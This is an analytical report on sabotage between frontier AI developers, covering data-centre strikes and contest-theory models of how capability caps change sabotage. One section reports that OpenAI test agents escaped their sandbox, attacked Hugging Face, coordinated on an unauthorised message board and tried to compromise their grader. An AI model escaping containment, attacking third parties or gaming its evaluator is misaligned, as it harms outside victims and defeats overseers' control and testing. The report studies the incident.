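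Yandex was in a better position to know the damage than the computing specialists Meduza relied on, who were inferring it from what usually happens in such fires. But Yandex also had an obvious reason to reassure its customers. Even by the company's account, the machines were still offline on 26 October, so the attack delayed work by more than two weeks. The true delay could be anything from weeks to years, although everyone knew at once that an attack had taken place and who was behind it.

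These strikes don't fit either main theory of sabotage between AI developers very well. Ukraine was retaliating for attacks on its own data centres, not holding back an AI leader or trying to overtake a close competitor. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race because Russia is far behind. A Kremlin-aligned university estimates that Russia is three to five years behind the United States and China. The strikes do show that drones can put a large data centre out of action, and that governments already at war will use them for that.

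### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped their isolated environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. According to Holland & Knight, about 95 per cent of the 1,200 ran an internal research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system grading them.

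The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

OpenAI believes that the agents were extremely focused on solving the test and had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). METR, which investigated independently, thought that they were mainly trying to work out how the scoring worked (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). On either account, OpenAI had not ordered an attack on a rival. The agents' behaviour also fails the rough test for sabotage and was closer to espionage, because the information would have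 been useful to the agents even if Hugging Face had come to no harm.

The incident still matters for sabotage between developers, partly because a victim can't easily tell whether an intrusion was ordered. Suppose Birch's agents break into Alder's systems while trying to cheat on a test. Alder sees an intrusion from a competitor and may retaliate before Birch has worked out what happened. If Birch had instead ordered the attack, it could blame its agents, and after July 2026 that excuse would be easier to believe.

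The incident also suggests that attacks could become cheap, because a developer that already has capable agents doesn't need to hire hundreds of hackers. A cap on training compute would do little to stop it from running those agents. But the incident also set back OpenAI, which paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and slowed its wider development work. An attack is a poor way to win a race if it forces the attacker to stop training, at least when the attacker's role becomes known.

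### How complete is the record?

The time from the act to its discovery, and then to the naming of a culprit, differs greatly between these cases:

| Case | Act | Discovery | Source named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, later version | From late 2009 | June 2010 | 2012, in press reports |
| ByteDance (alleged) | June and July 2024 | By August 2024 | By August 2024; public in October |
| OpenAI's agents | 11 to 13 July 2026 | By 16 July | 20 July |
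| AWS sites in the Emirates | 1 March 2026 | At once | Within days |
| Yandex sites | From 8 October 2026 | At once | Within days |

A drone strike is almost certain to be recorded, but quiet tampering may be discovered only by luck. Stuxnet became public because copies escaped from Natanz and spread to more than 60,000 computers. If the worm had stayed inside the plant, the broken centrifuges might still be blamed on bad engineering. Victims may also prefer to say nothing. ByteDance dismissed its intern but did not comment publicly until social-media posts forced it to, about two months later.

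The absence of a documented attack by one frontier developer on another is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. In the earlier example, Alder could prove who was responsible for only 10 per cent of attacks. Even if it always publishes its proof, the chance that n independent attacks leave no documented case is 0.9ⁿ, which is 59 per cent for five attacks and 12 per cent for twenty. An empty record would then be fairly good evidence against routine sabotage, but very weak evidence against a handful of attacks. If each attack had only a 2 per cent chance of being documented, the chance that twenty attacks would leave no documented case would be about 67 per cent.

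The same problem affects estimates of how much damage sabotage does. Victims can repair what they discover, so the most damaging attacks may be the ones they still think were accidents. Stuxnet's fairly modest effect could therefore be a poor guide to what a better-hidden attack would achieve.

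## Why does contest theory predict more sabotage between equal rivals?

No public case shows one frontier developer sabotaging another, so the prediction that a cap would increase sabotage rests mainly on economic theory. The theory started with office promotions. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) modelled workers who compete for a prize and can win it only by working. They showed that if the workers don't mind risk, a firm can do as well by giving the prize to whoever produces more as by paying each worker for his output.

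In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, Lazear (1989) modelled workers who can sabotage each other as well as work. When pay depends on relative performance, a worker gains as much from lowering a colleague's output as from raising their own by the same amount. Lazear concluded that firms should narrow the gap between the winner's and loser's pay to make sabotage less attractive, although Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that this also weakens the incentive to work.

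Tachibanaki and Takeuchi (2004), in *Treatment of Hawks and Doves*, apply Lazear's equations to "hawks", workers who find sabotage less burdensome than honest effort. If sabotage is half as burdensome, two equally able hawks each do twice as much sabotage as work, and output falls below zero. Tachibanaki and Takeuchi acknowledge that the negative figure results from a very simple production function, but the example illustrates that the theory allows sabotage to exceed productive effort.

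The two hawks in Lazear's tournament are equally able, so Brown and Chowdhury gave the rivals different abilities to find out what happens when a strong rival and a weak one become more alike.

### The model, step by step

Let Alder be number 1 and Birch number 2. Alder's output is

y₁ = a₁ + e₁ − αs₂ + ε₁

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| y₁ | Alder's output, such as the final score of its model |
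| a₁ | Alder's ability: the strength it has before either company chooses anything |
| e₁ | Alder's productive effort |
| s₂ | Birch's sabotage |
| α | How much output Alder loses for each unit of Birch's sabotage (less than 1) |
| ε₁ | Alder's luck, good or bad |

Birch's output has the same form with the numbers swapped. The company with the higher output wins the prize v, and the gap Δ is a₁ − a₂. Putting the two outputs side by side and rearranging, Alder wins if

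Δ + (e₁ − e₂) + α(s₁ − s₂) > ε₂ − ε₁

The left side is Alder's lead after both companies have trained and attacked. The right side is how much luckier Birch was. Birch wins only if its advantage in luck is bigger than Alder's lead.

Write G(x) for the probability that Birch's advantage in luck is less than x. Alder's expected profit is then

v·G(Δ + (e₁ − e₂) + α(s₁ − s₂)) − c(e₁, s₁)

where c is the total cost of Alder's effort and sabotage. Brown and Chowdhury let c include the expected punishment for sabotage.

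Alder will add sabotage until the last unit costs as much as it brings in. One more unit cuts Birch's output by α, so it adds α to Alder's lead. If Alder's lead grows by a small amount h, its chance of winning grows by about g × h, where g is the density of the difference in luck (the slope of G). The last unit of sabotage is therefore worth α·g·v. The last unit of effort adds a full unit to the lead, so it is worth g·v.

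Birch faces exactly the same g, because any chance of winning that Alder gains is one that Birch loses. If the two companies also have the same costs and want the prize equally, they choose the same effort and the same sabotage. The terms e₁ − e₂ and s₁ − s₂ are then zero, which leaves only the original gap inside g:

α·g(Δ)·v = marginal cost of sabotage

Brown and Chowdhury drop the α when they simplify this condition, apparently by mistake, since their previous equation includes it. With or without the α, a higher g(Δ) means more sabotage, because each further unit of sabotage costs more than the last.

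g(Δ) measures how often luck brings the two companies almost exactly level, so that a little sabotage decides the winner. It is highest when Δ is zero because small differences in luck are more common than large ones. If the companies start level, they finish close together whenever their luck is similar. If Alder starts far ahead, Birch needs far better luck than Alder to draw level, so most of the time a little sabotage just means that Birch loses by slightly less.

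If neither company can reach the other's systems, α is zero and neither sabotages the other. Brown and Chowdhury say that their result doesn't apply to such contests, and they give innovation tournaments as an example. Companies that run their work on networked computers and hire each other's staff can usually reach each other's systems, so this exemption probably doesn't cover AI developers, even though they also compete to innovate.

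### A worked example

Suppose the difference in luck follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Let v = 1, α = 0.5 and the cost be (e² + s²)/2. The marginal cost is then e for effort and s for sabotage, so each company chooses e = g(Δ) and s = 0.5·g(Δ).

To match the earlier figures, let one unit of output be 20 points on the companies' test and v = 1 be the $600 million prize. Gaps of 2, 1 and 0 units are then 40, 20 and 0 points, the gaps with no ceiling, a ceiling of 80,000 chips and a ceiling of 50,000 chips respectively.

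| Gap Δ | Alder's chance of winning | Effort by each | Sabotage by each | Each company's spending on sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7% | 0.054 | 0.027 | $0.2 million |
| 1 | 84.1% | 0.242 | 0.121 | $4.4 million |
| 0 | 50% | 0.399 | 0.199 | $11.9 million |

Sabotage rises more than sevenfold when the gap between the rivals falls from 2 to 0. Spending on sabotage rises about 55-fold, because each extra unit costs more than the last. The dollar figures depend entirely on the invented prize and costs.

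The bell curve is almost flat near zero, so closing the last half-unit of the gap raises sabotage by only 13 per cent, from 0.176 to 0.199. If Amodei is right that American developers are within a few months of each other, they may already be on this flat part of the curve. A cap would then add little sabotage between them at first, and its main effect would be to stop the gap from widening, which would have reduced sabotage. A cap could add more sabotage between an American leader and a Chinese follower, if the gap between them is more like 1 or 2 units.

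The condition depends only on Δ, so a handicap and a head start of the same size have identical effects in this model. Because the bell curve is symmetric, a rule that overcorrected and put Birch one unit ahead would bring sabotage back down to 0.121.

Productive effort also rises as the gap narrows, and by the same proportion, so sabotage is half of productive effort at every gap in the table. Brown and Chowdhury warn in their introduction that close contests may see more effort "diverted to destruction", but these results show no diversion. When the gap is narrower, an extra unit of either productive effort or sabotage raises the chance of winning by more, so the companies do more of both. The amount each company adds to its own score, after subtracting the damage from its rival's sabotage, rises from 0.04 units at a gap of 2 to 0.30 at a gap of 0. People who want a cap in order to slow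 AI down might therefore worry at least as much about the extra productive effort as about the sabotage.

The companies may also value the prize differently. The one that values it more then does more of everything, whatever its ability. Levelling can also increase sabotage more for that company, contrary to Brown and Chowdhury's argument that the increase is largest for the rival that values the prize less. If Alder values the prize at 2 and Birch values it at 1, and the other figures stay the same, closing the gap from 1 to 0 raises Alder's sabotage from 0.187 to 0.360 and Birch's from 0.093 to 0.180. Both nearly double, but Alder's increase is twice as large.

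### When the cap limits effort itself

Extra weight slows a horse, but its jockey can still try as hard as he likes. A ceiling on training compute, by contrast, limits what a developer may put into improving its AI model, so in the contest model it restricts e as well as, or instead of, a.

In the worked example, limiting e wouldn't change sabotage at all, because the example assumes that the amount of training a company does doesn't affect how hard sabotage is. That assumption is probably unrealistic, since training and sabotage need the same skilled engineers, who can't do both at once. Brown and Chowdhury assume that doing more of either activity makes the other harder, but they don't work out what happens when a rule limits one of them.

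The following extension is an illustration made for this report, not a result from the literature. It adds 0.25·e·s to the cost, where e is effort and s is sabotage, so the marginal cost of sabotage becomes s + 0.25·e. For two equal rivals with no cap, effort is 0.372 and sabotage is 0.106. If a rule limits each rival to half that effort, 0.186, sabotage rises by 44 per cent to 0.153, because engineers who can no longer train models have time to work on sabotage.

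Unlike levelling, capping effort changes the mix, raising sabotage from 29 per cent of effort to 82 per cent. The effects of levelling and capping can also add up. With the same costs and a gap of 1, sabotage starts at 0.065. Closing the gap raises it to 0.106, and halving effort as well raises it to 0.153, so a compute cap that did both would more than double sabotage.

If training and sabotage overlap more, so that the extra cost is 0.5·e·s, equal rivals do no sabotage while training is unrestricted, because their people are too valuable in training to move. Halving training effort then raises sabotage from zero to 0.100. So the absence of sabotage before a cap would be weak evidence that developers would refrain from it under one.

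Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a model by Deutscher and colleagues with a similar mechanism. Contestants who gain less from honest effort do less of it and substitute sabotage. A cap would reduce every developer's gain from honest effort to some extent. How much sabotage follows depends on how easily developers can move staff and money between the two activities, and the value of 0.25 used for this is only a guess.

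Whether a cap raises or lowers sabotage also depends on what it covers. A rule might limit effort and sabotage together, perhaps because attacks need the same scarce chips as training. Under the simple cost, halving each company's combined total leads the companies to cut sabotage from 0.199 to 0.050, because it was the less productive use of a unit. But a cap on training compute alone would leave a developer free to use its remaining chips for attacks.

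### Does existing strength add to effort or multiply it?

Brown and Chowdhury assume that a contestant's performance is its ability plus its effort. One unit of training would then improve Alder's model as much as Birch's, however far apart the companies are in ability. This is doubtful for AI, because developers use their best models to help build the next ones, so a stronger developer probably gets more from the same effort.

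The difference matters because inequality doesn't always reduce effort in the way the usual account describes, with the weaker side giving up and the stronger side relaxing. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, review the common models of one-round contests and find that inequality can either lower or raise total productive effort. They call models in which two unequal rivals always make equal efforts, as Alder and Birch do here, a "knife-edge" case.

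In one of Drugov and Ryvkin's counterexamples, each rival's strength multiplies its own effort and shrinks the other's, and total effort is lowest when the two are equal. The example works only if neither rival is more than about 13 per cent stronger, because beyond that the stronger rival's chance of winning would exceed 100 per cent. Within that range, total effort rises by less than 1 per cent. Drugov and Ryvkin also leave out sabotage, so their paper weakens the reasoning behind the prediction but doesn't test the prediction.

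*Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) also finds that sabotage can be greater when rivals' productivity is similar. In its model, sabotage scales down the rival's performance instead of subtracting from it. The result is weaker than Brown and Chowdhury's, because it shows only that sabotage can be greater. Still, the link between closeness and sabotage evidently doesn't depend on modelling sabotage as subtraction.

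### What kind of luck do AI developers have?

The example's result depends heavily on the bell curve. If every difference in luck within some range were equally likely, g would be flat there, and narrowing the gap within that range wouldn't affect sabotage. Drugov and Ryvkin note that when the two rivals' luck is independent and follows the same distribution, g has a single peak if that distribution does.

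AI research may not meet this condition, because progress sometimes comes in jumps. Suppose each company has a 50 per cent chance of a breakthrough worth 4 units, on top of the usual bell-curve luck. Half the time, both companies have a breakthrough or neither does. Otherwise one of them jumps 4 units ahead of where it would have been. The difference in luck now has three peaks, at −4, 0 and 4, and sabotage with the original costs looks like this:

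| Gap Δ | Sabotage by each |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.020 |
| 0 | 0.100 |

At a gap of 4, a breakthrough by Birch alone would bring the companies level, so a small push could decide the winner. At a gap of 2, one company ends up clearly ahead whether one of them has a breakthrough or neither does. Narrowing the gap from 4 to 2 therefore reduces sabotage by more than half, and closing it completely then increases sabotage fivefold. Equal rivals still sabotage most under any distribution of luck, as long as both draw from the same one independently. This can fail if, for example, the follower makes much riskier bets than the leader.

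Sabotage depends on the amount of luck as well as the shape of its distribution. According to the summary of *Sabotage* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on contests, contests whose outcomes respond strongly to effort may create a large incentive for sabotage. In the worked example, this is true only for close rivals. Halving the spread of luck doubles sabotage at a gap of 0, from 0.199 to 0.399, but cuts it at a gap of 1, from 0.121 to 0.054. More accurate capability tests would leave less to chance in deciding who is ahead, so they would increase sabotage in close races and reduce it in lopsided ones.

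### Is the prize fixed?

In Brown and Chowdhury's model, someone always wins, and the prize is the same whatever the rivals do. Chowdhury and Gürtler note that every sabotage model they review fixes the total chance of winning in this way, but that it needn't be fixed in patent races. It needn't be fixed in AI either, since both companies can fail if the government sets a minimum score. Sabotage is then worth less relative to training than Brown and Chowdhury's model implies.

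Rivals may also have some choice over what they compete for. Chung's *Target Setting in Contests with Sabotage* models two unequal contestants who first choose how large a prize to aim for, and a larger target makes productive effort harder. In equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing its own plan, neither sabotages the other. A developer choosing between a modest product and a frontier system is in a slightly similar position, but the value of its target usually depends on what its rivals build.

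A cap could make winning less valuable, for instance by ruling out the most powerful systems. In the worked example, closing the gap from 1 to 0 while cutting the prize by 40 per cent would slightly reduce sabotage.

### One round or many?

Alder and Birch make all their choices at once and then find out who has won. Real developers release model after model and can respond to each other between releases. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) represents an AI race as at least five rounds, with nine on average. A company advances by 1 in each round if it develops its model safely and by 1.5 if it doesn't. Two companies that start level could be 4.5 units apart after nine rounds, so a rule that equalised them at the start would not keep them equal.

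A lead in a long race also changes how much each rival values winning the next round. Drugov and Ryvkin explain that in contests with many stages, the leader often values another win more, because it brings overall victory closer, while a win only draws the follower level. In Brown and Chowdhury's model, the rival that values the prize more sabotages more. So a leader might attack more than a follower, even though a one-round model with equal prizes predicts no difference.

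The incentive to sabotage also depends on whether rivals act before or after choosing their effort. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a model by Kräkel in which rivals first choose whether to help or sabotage each other and only then choose their productive effort. A contestant may prefer to help its opponent, because both put in less effort when the contest is less equal. Birch would face the same consideration if it could attack Alder before training began, since narrowing the gap would commit it to a race that takes more effort. With the figures from the worked example and a gap of 1, this extra effort reduces Birch's gain from a small attack by about a quarter. Alder's gain is about a quarter larger, because extending its lead would reduce the effort it needs to put in.

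The assumption that a contest has only one round is doubtful for AI, and dropping it doesn't shift the answer consistently in one direction. *Sabotaging Potential Rivals* (2005) studies an elimination contest, in which winners go on to face other winners. With some combinations of ability, only the strongest contestant engages in sabotage, and with others nobody does.

### Large attacks and large prizes

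Each company in the model adjusts its sabotage in small steps until a further increase would no longer benefit it overall. This may be a fair description of negative advertising or low-level interference. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes sabotage ranging from cyberattacks and model poisoning to the destruction of data centres and chip supply chains, and the model fits the upper end of that range poorly.

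An attacker can't destroy 3 per cent more of a data centre because the marginal return has risen slightly. It has to consider the whole change in its chance of winning, and g(Δ) gives only the effect of a very small amount of sabotage. An attack that cut Alder's output by 2 units would raise Birch's chance of winning by 47.7 percentage points whether Alder started level or 2 units ahead. The gain would be largest, at 68 points, if Alder started 1 unit ahead.

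The equations also can't predict how much sabotage would occur if the prize is too large, because they then no longer describe an equilibrium. Suppose equal rivals compete for a prize of 5 instead of 1, with the same luck and costs. Under the equations, each spends about 2.49 for an even chance of winning, which leaves an expected profit of 0.01. Either could raise its expected profit to 0.03 by spending nothing and winning only if its rival had terrible luck. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the race to human-level AI as close to winner-takes-all, with little left for whoever comes second. If so, the prize may be too large for these equations to apply.

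### What if everyone could lose?

However hard Alder and Birch compete, the most either can lose is the prize and the money it has spent. People often propose caps because they fear something much worse. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, AI research creates a risk of disaster that all the competing firms share. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that two rivals will release dangerous systems too early even if each takes full account of its own loss in a disaster, because neither counts the other's loss.

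A shared danger gives each company another reason to sabotage its rival. Suppose each unit of output by either company adds 0.1 to the loss that each expects from a disaster. Training then increases a company's own expected loss, while sabotage reduces it by preventing some of the rival's dangerous progress. At a gap of 0, productive effort falls from 0.399 to 0.299 and sabotage rises from 0.199 to 0.249. At a gap of 2, the companies stop making productive effort, and sabotage almost triples, from 0.027 to 0.077.

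Equal rivals still do the most sabotage, but closing the gap from 2 to 0 now multiplies sabotage by about three instead of seven, because the part that comes from fear doesn't depend on who is ahead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* likewise describes two motives states might have for sabotage, to deny a rival a strategic advantage and to stop it from building AI that its makers can't control. A cap that made AI safer would weaken the second motive even as it strengthened the first. An attack could also increase the danger, for example by damaging the safeguards on a rival's model, and a company that considered this would have less reason to attack.

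## Who is attacked when there are several rivals?

Suppose a third company, Cedar, also wants the government contract. If Birch ruins one of Alder's training runs, Cedar's chances improve too, even though Cedar neither paid for the attack nor risked punishment. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, studied this problem among lobbyists, who can promote their own cause or damage a particular competitor's. Damaging one competitor helps all the others, so Konrad calls sabotage a "small number" phenomenon.

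### Why more rivals mean less sabotage

Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, provides a formula for the size of this effect. When n companies have equal chances of winning, each chooses its effort and sabotage so that

marginal cost of effort = g·v

marginal cost of sabotage = α·g·v/(n − 1)

Here g is how much one more unit of a company's own output adds to its chance of winning. As before, v is the prize and α is the damage from one unit of sabotage, which Münster sets at 1. With two companies, the condition is the same as in the two-player model.

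The n − 1 appears because all of Alder's rivals gain when Alder is sabotaged. A unit of sabotage lowers Alder's chance of winning by α·g, and the other n − 1 companies, including Birch, each gain an equal share of that. Extra training helps Birch against every rival at once, so Birch keeps the whole gain.

The next table uses the figures from the earlier worked example, including the $600 million prize, and assumes that the companies start level.

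| Companies | Effort by each | Sabotage by each | Sabotage as a share of effort | Each company's spending on sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.399 | 0.199 | 50% | $11.9 million |
| 3 | 0.399 | 0.100 | 25% | $3.0 million |
| 6 | 0.299 | 0.030 | 10% | $0.3 million |

Total sabotage falls as well, from 0.40 with two companies to 0.18 with six, even though there are three times as many potential saboteurs.

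The calculation assumes that each extra attack costs a company more than the last, whoever the target is, perhaps because one team carries out all of them. If a company could instead run a separate operation against each rival, with the costs of each operation rising separately, the effect would be much weaker. Each company would then do 0.199 units of sabotage in total whether there were two companies or three, and 0.149 if there were six.

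Attacks that hurt every rival at once avoid the problem. In one laboratory experiment that Chowdhury and Gürtler review, sabotage reduced the output of all the saboteur's opponents, and the number of contestants did not affect how much people sabotaged.

*Disclosure Policy in Contests with Sabotage and Group Size Uncertainty* (Stäbler, 2024) reports a laboratory test of a version of Konrad's model. Participants could spend money on improving their own performance or on damaging other people's. Sabotage also reduced a donation to charity, which depended on the whole group's performance. Participants sabotaged less in larger groups, as the model predicts, but those in groups of three, four and five still sabotaged more than predicted. Stäbler suggests that they enjoyed winning or were spiteful, and he doubts that adding contestants is a good way to reduce sabotage. Real developers also risk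 prosecution and retaliation, so the experiment is probably a better guide to whether they would sabotage less with more rivals than to how much they would sabotage.

Sabotage is also less worthwhile when there is a rival nobody can sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a model in which a firm considers outsiders for a promotion. Its employees can sabotage only each other, which doesn't help them against the outsiders, so they put more effort into their work. Similarly, Alder and Birch would have less to gain from attacking each other if a foreign developer whose systems neither could enter were competing for the same prize.

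### Why the strongest rival attracts attacks

Chowdhury and Gürtler trace the idea to a 1954 paper by Martin Shubik about a duel between three people. The best shooter may not be the most likely to survive, because the other two both have reason to shoot at him first.

The same is true of companies. Suppose Alder starts one unit ahead of Birch and Cedar, which are level. With the same luck as in the earlier example, a little damage to Alder raises Birch's chance of winning 3.5 times as much as the same damage to Cedar. Weakening Cedar usually doesn't help Birch, because Alder would still be ahead.

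*Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments* (Chen, 2003) also finds that abler people attract more attacks. In the simplest version of Münster's model, sabotage of the abler contestants leaves everyone with the same chance of winning. If Alder still had a better chance than Cedar, Birch could raise its own chance by moving some of its sabotage from Cedar to Alder, without increasing the total.

This complete levelling can happen only if the contestants aren't too unequal to begin with. In Münster's example, effort and sabotage both cost more for weaker contestants. With one strong contestant and two weak ones, their chances of winning can become equal only if the weak pair's costs are no more than 1.6 times the strong one's. Above that ratio, the weak pair direct all their sabotage at the strong contestant, who still wins more often than they do.

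Chen's model doesn't produce complete levelling, because each further attack on the same victim does less damage than the last. That assumption seems more realistic for AI developers, because once Birch has ruined Alder's training run, Cedar can't do much more harm by attacking it too.

Contestants attract attacks by being vulnerable as well as by being strong. Münster shows that those who are easy to sabotage suffer more of it and win less often. A developer with average models and poor security could therefore be a more tempting target than a well-defended leader.

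There is some evidence that more able competitors attract more attacks. Male bowerbirds wreck the decorated structures that other males build to attract mates, and according to Chowdhury and Gürtler, they do more damage to structures that have been given extra berries. In an experiment described in Amegashie's literature review (2013), strong contestants sabotaged each other more than they sabotaged weak ones.

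The largest body of evidence is from Threadless, a website where people submit designs to a contest and rate each other's entries. *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (Riedl, Grad and Lettl, 2024) analysed 38 million ratings by 75,000 people over ten years. It compared the ratings members gave in weeks when they were competing with those they gave as neutral outsiders. Less skilled competitors tended to promote their own entries, while more skilled ones gave unfairly low ratings to their closest competitors but were lenient towards people who posed no threat. The more skilled competitors did this despite having many rivals, probably because giving a low rating takes almost no effort. Konrad's argument applies less strongly to attacks that are this easy.

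### Does this discourage the best contestants?

If sabotage makes everyone's chances of winning equal, being more able may lower a developer's expected profit. Suppose Alder can do the same amount of training as its rivals for a third less money. In Münster's example, it does 50 per cent more training and spends 50 per cent more on it, but still wins only one time in three, so its expected profit would be higher if it were less able. Münster concludes that the most able contestants may stay out, although with some other cost curves ability still raises expected profit.

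The Threadless data suggest the opposite for skilled people. High-skilled targets of sabotage became more likely to enter future contests, while low-skilled targets became less likely to. Riedl and colleagues think skilled members found the fierce competition engaging. This is only weak evidence about AI developers, since a bad rating does far less harm than the loss of a training run. Still, a developer that has already spent billions of dollars seems unlikely to drop out for fear of sabotage, and more likely to hide how well it is doing.

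### When a lead makes a company a target

Contestants who compete over several rounds can see who is ahead and use that to choose whom to attack. In Gürtler and Münster's *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments* (2010), people make less effort in the early rounds because rivals later sabotage whoever leads early. A later experiment with three-person contests, which Chowdhury and Gürtler review, supported this. People sabotaged whoever was leading before the final round, and the prospect of sabotage discouraged early effort. When the experimenters kept the interim scores secret, people worked harder at the start.

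Alder can train a better model without telling anyone, whereas the people in the experiment had public scores and could avoid taking the lead only by working less. The threat of sabotage might therefore slow Alder's releases and publications more than its research. Birch and Cedar would then have to guess which company to attack, and they might guess wrong.

The model's prediction holds only if rivals can still catch the leader going into the last round. If Alder were certain to win, attacking it would be pointless. A cap on capability prevents any company from getting that far ahead, so it could give rivals a reason to attack the leader for as long as the race lasts.

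The leader isn't always the target in these models. Gürtler and Münster also find cases in which contestants attack weak rivals early on to get rid of them. *Sabotaging Potential Rivals* models an elimination contest in which the strongest contestant may help the weaker player in the other semi-final, to face an easier opponent later. Similarly, a company that expected to win at home and then compete abroad might sabotage the strongest foreign developer before the two had competed for anything, so that it would face a weaker foreign champion.

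### Do favourites or underdogs sabotage more?

In the two-company model, Alder and Birch sabotage each other equally, whatever the gap between them. A 2013 study of German professional football by Deutscher and colleagues, which Chowdhury and Gürtler review, suggests that underdogs sabotage more. Deutscher and colleagues counted fouls as sabotage, and the match data fitted the predictions of their model, mentioned earlier, in which those who gain less from honest effort, here the weaker teams, turn to sabotage instead.

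The pattern is similar in judo. Balafoutas and colleagues studied 1,422 fights and counted penalised defensive moves as sabotage. These moves were more common among lower-ranked fighters and against higher-ranked opponents.

Both results could also be explained by the weaker side spending more of the match defending, which gives it more occasions to foul. But Chowdhury and Gürtler also report a laboratory experiment in which people sabotaged the better player more in two-person contests. Underdogs therefore probably do more sabotage, though sport is a poor guide to how much more.

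If Deutscher and colleagues are right about the reason, a head start that made Birch's training more productive would give Birch a reason to move people from sabotage to training. A handicap that made Alder's training less productive would instead give Alder a reason to move people from training to sabotage, and it wouldn't make training any more attractive to Birch. Most proposed caps are more like the handicap than the head start.

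### What a cap does to three companies

The effect of a cap also depends on how many companies it leaves at the front. The table shows how much sabotage each of three companies suffers, using the earlier figures and again treating 20 points on the test as one unit of output. All three have the same costs and want the same prize.

| Scores of Alder, Birch and Cedar | Against Alder | Against Birch | Against Cedar | Total |
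|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 60, 60 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 60, 60, 60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 100, 80, 40 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 80, 80, 40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

In the first row, Alder is the obvious target. A ceiling of 60 reduces the sabotage against it by about 40 per cent, but Birch and Cedar each suffer more than twice as much as before. Total sabotage rises by a fifth. Without Cedar, the same ceiling would increase sabotage by almost two-thirds.

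In the third row, Alder and Birch are both far ahead of Cedar. A cap of 80 makes the two leaders equal but leaves Cedar too weak to matter. This recreates the two-company case, and total sabotage rises by about two-thirds. A cap of 40 would make all three equal and reduce total sabotage to only 0.30. So a strict cap could cause less sabotage than a moderate one, as long as it didn't make the prize more valuable.

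The effect of a cap on sabotage therefore depends on how many companies could realistically win once it is in force. A dozen companies far behind would make almost no difference. If a cap on American developers kept only the top two level, the two-company prediction would be roughly right for them. If four or five were level, each would gain much less by attacking any one of the others, although the victim of an attack would also have more suspects to consider.

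### Allies, suppliers and investors

Konrad assumes that an attacker doesn't care which of its rivals benefits from the attack, but governments often do care. Suppose six equal companies compete, three in each of two countries. If one of them sabotages a foreign company, it gets a fifth of what the victim loses, and the other four get the rest. A government that wanted any of its own companies to win would count three-fifths as a gain. It would have three times as much reason to attack as a single company would, so having many developers protects less against sabotage by states than by companies.

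An alliance can also change who the best target is. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a model of a contest between teams in which it may be best to direct all sabotage at the other team's weakest member. This happens when the members' efforts complement each other and extra effort brings diminishing returns. A state that wanted to slow down a rival alliance might therefore attack a small supplier rather than the alliance's best laboratory, which depends on that supplier.

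Some members may not want their own side to win. *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize* (Baik and Lee, 2025) uses the example of regions competing to host an airport, which some residents want for the jobs and others oppose because of the noise. In one of the model's two possible outcomes, the only person in each region who acts is the one who would lose most from the airport, and that person sabotages the region's own bid. A junior partner in an AI alliance might be in this position if it expected the senior partner to dominate it after winning.

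Total sabotage also falls in another model that Chowdhury and Gürtler review, in which contestants may form coalitions. If a larger coalition is only slightly more likely to win, everyone joins and sabotage stops. Chowdhury and Gürtler warn that this is feasible only in some situations. A coalition of competing companies would also have to comply with antitrust law.

Sharing a supplier makes two companies less likely to attack each other through it. If Alder and Birch rent computing power from the same provider, neither gains an advantage over the other by disrupting it. But Cedar, which uses a different provider, can damage both with one attack. If the three companies are equal, this doubles what Cedar gains from a unit of sabotage, making it as valuable as it would be if Cedar had only one rival.

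A shared investor has more reason to oppose sabotage. Suppose the same fund owns equal stakes in Alder and Birch, and Birch attacks Alder and cuts its chance of winning by two percentage points. Birch and Cedar each gain one point, so the fund loses two points through Alder and gains only one through Birch. The fund would want Birch to stop, but Birch's managers may care only about Birch and would be unlikely to tell the fund about the attack.

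## What happened to sabotage when real contests were equalised?

Contest theory predicts more sabotage when a rule makes rivals more even. In British horse racing, jockeys did interfere with each other more often in levelled races. But in a laboratory experiment testing the same prediction, students usually sabotaged each other no more under a levelling rule than without one, and sometimes much less. Nobody has tested this on AI developers, so predicting how they would respond depends largely on why the two results differ.

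### British horse races

Brown and Chowdhury compared ordinary horse races with handicaps, in which the better horses carry extra weight, using data from 19,635 British races in 2011 and 2012. The weights made races more even. The favourite won 41 per cent of ordinary races but only 27.5 per cent of handicaps.

They counted interference, such as knocking into another horse or forcing it off its line, as sabotage if the race stewards found the jockey guilty, but not if the stewards ruled it an accident.

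| | Handicaps | Other races |
|---|---|---|
| Races | 11,766 | 7,869 |
| Runners | 115,023 | 68,023 |
| Guilty of interference | 787 | 312 |
| Share of runners | 0.68% | 0.46% |
| Races per guilty case | 15 | 25 |

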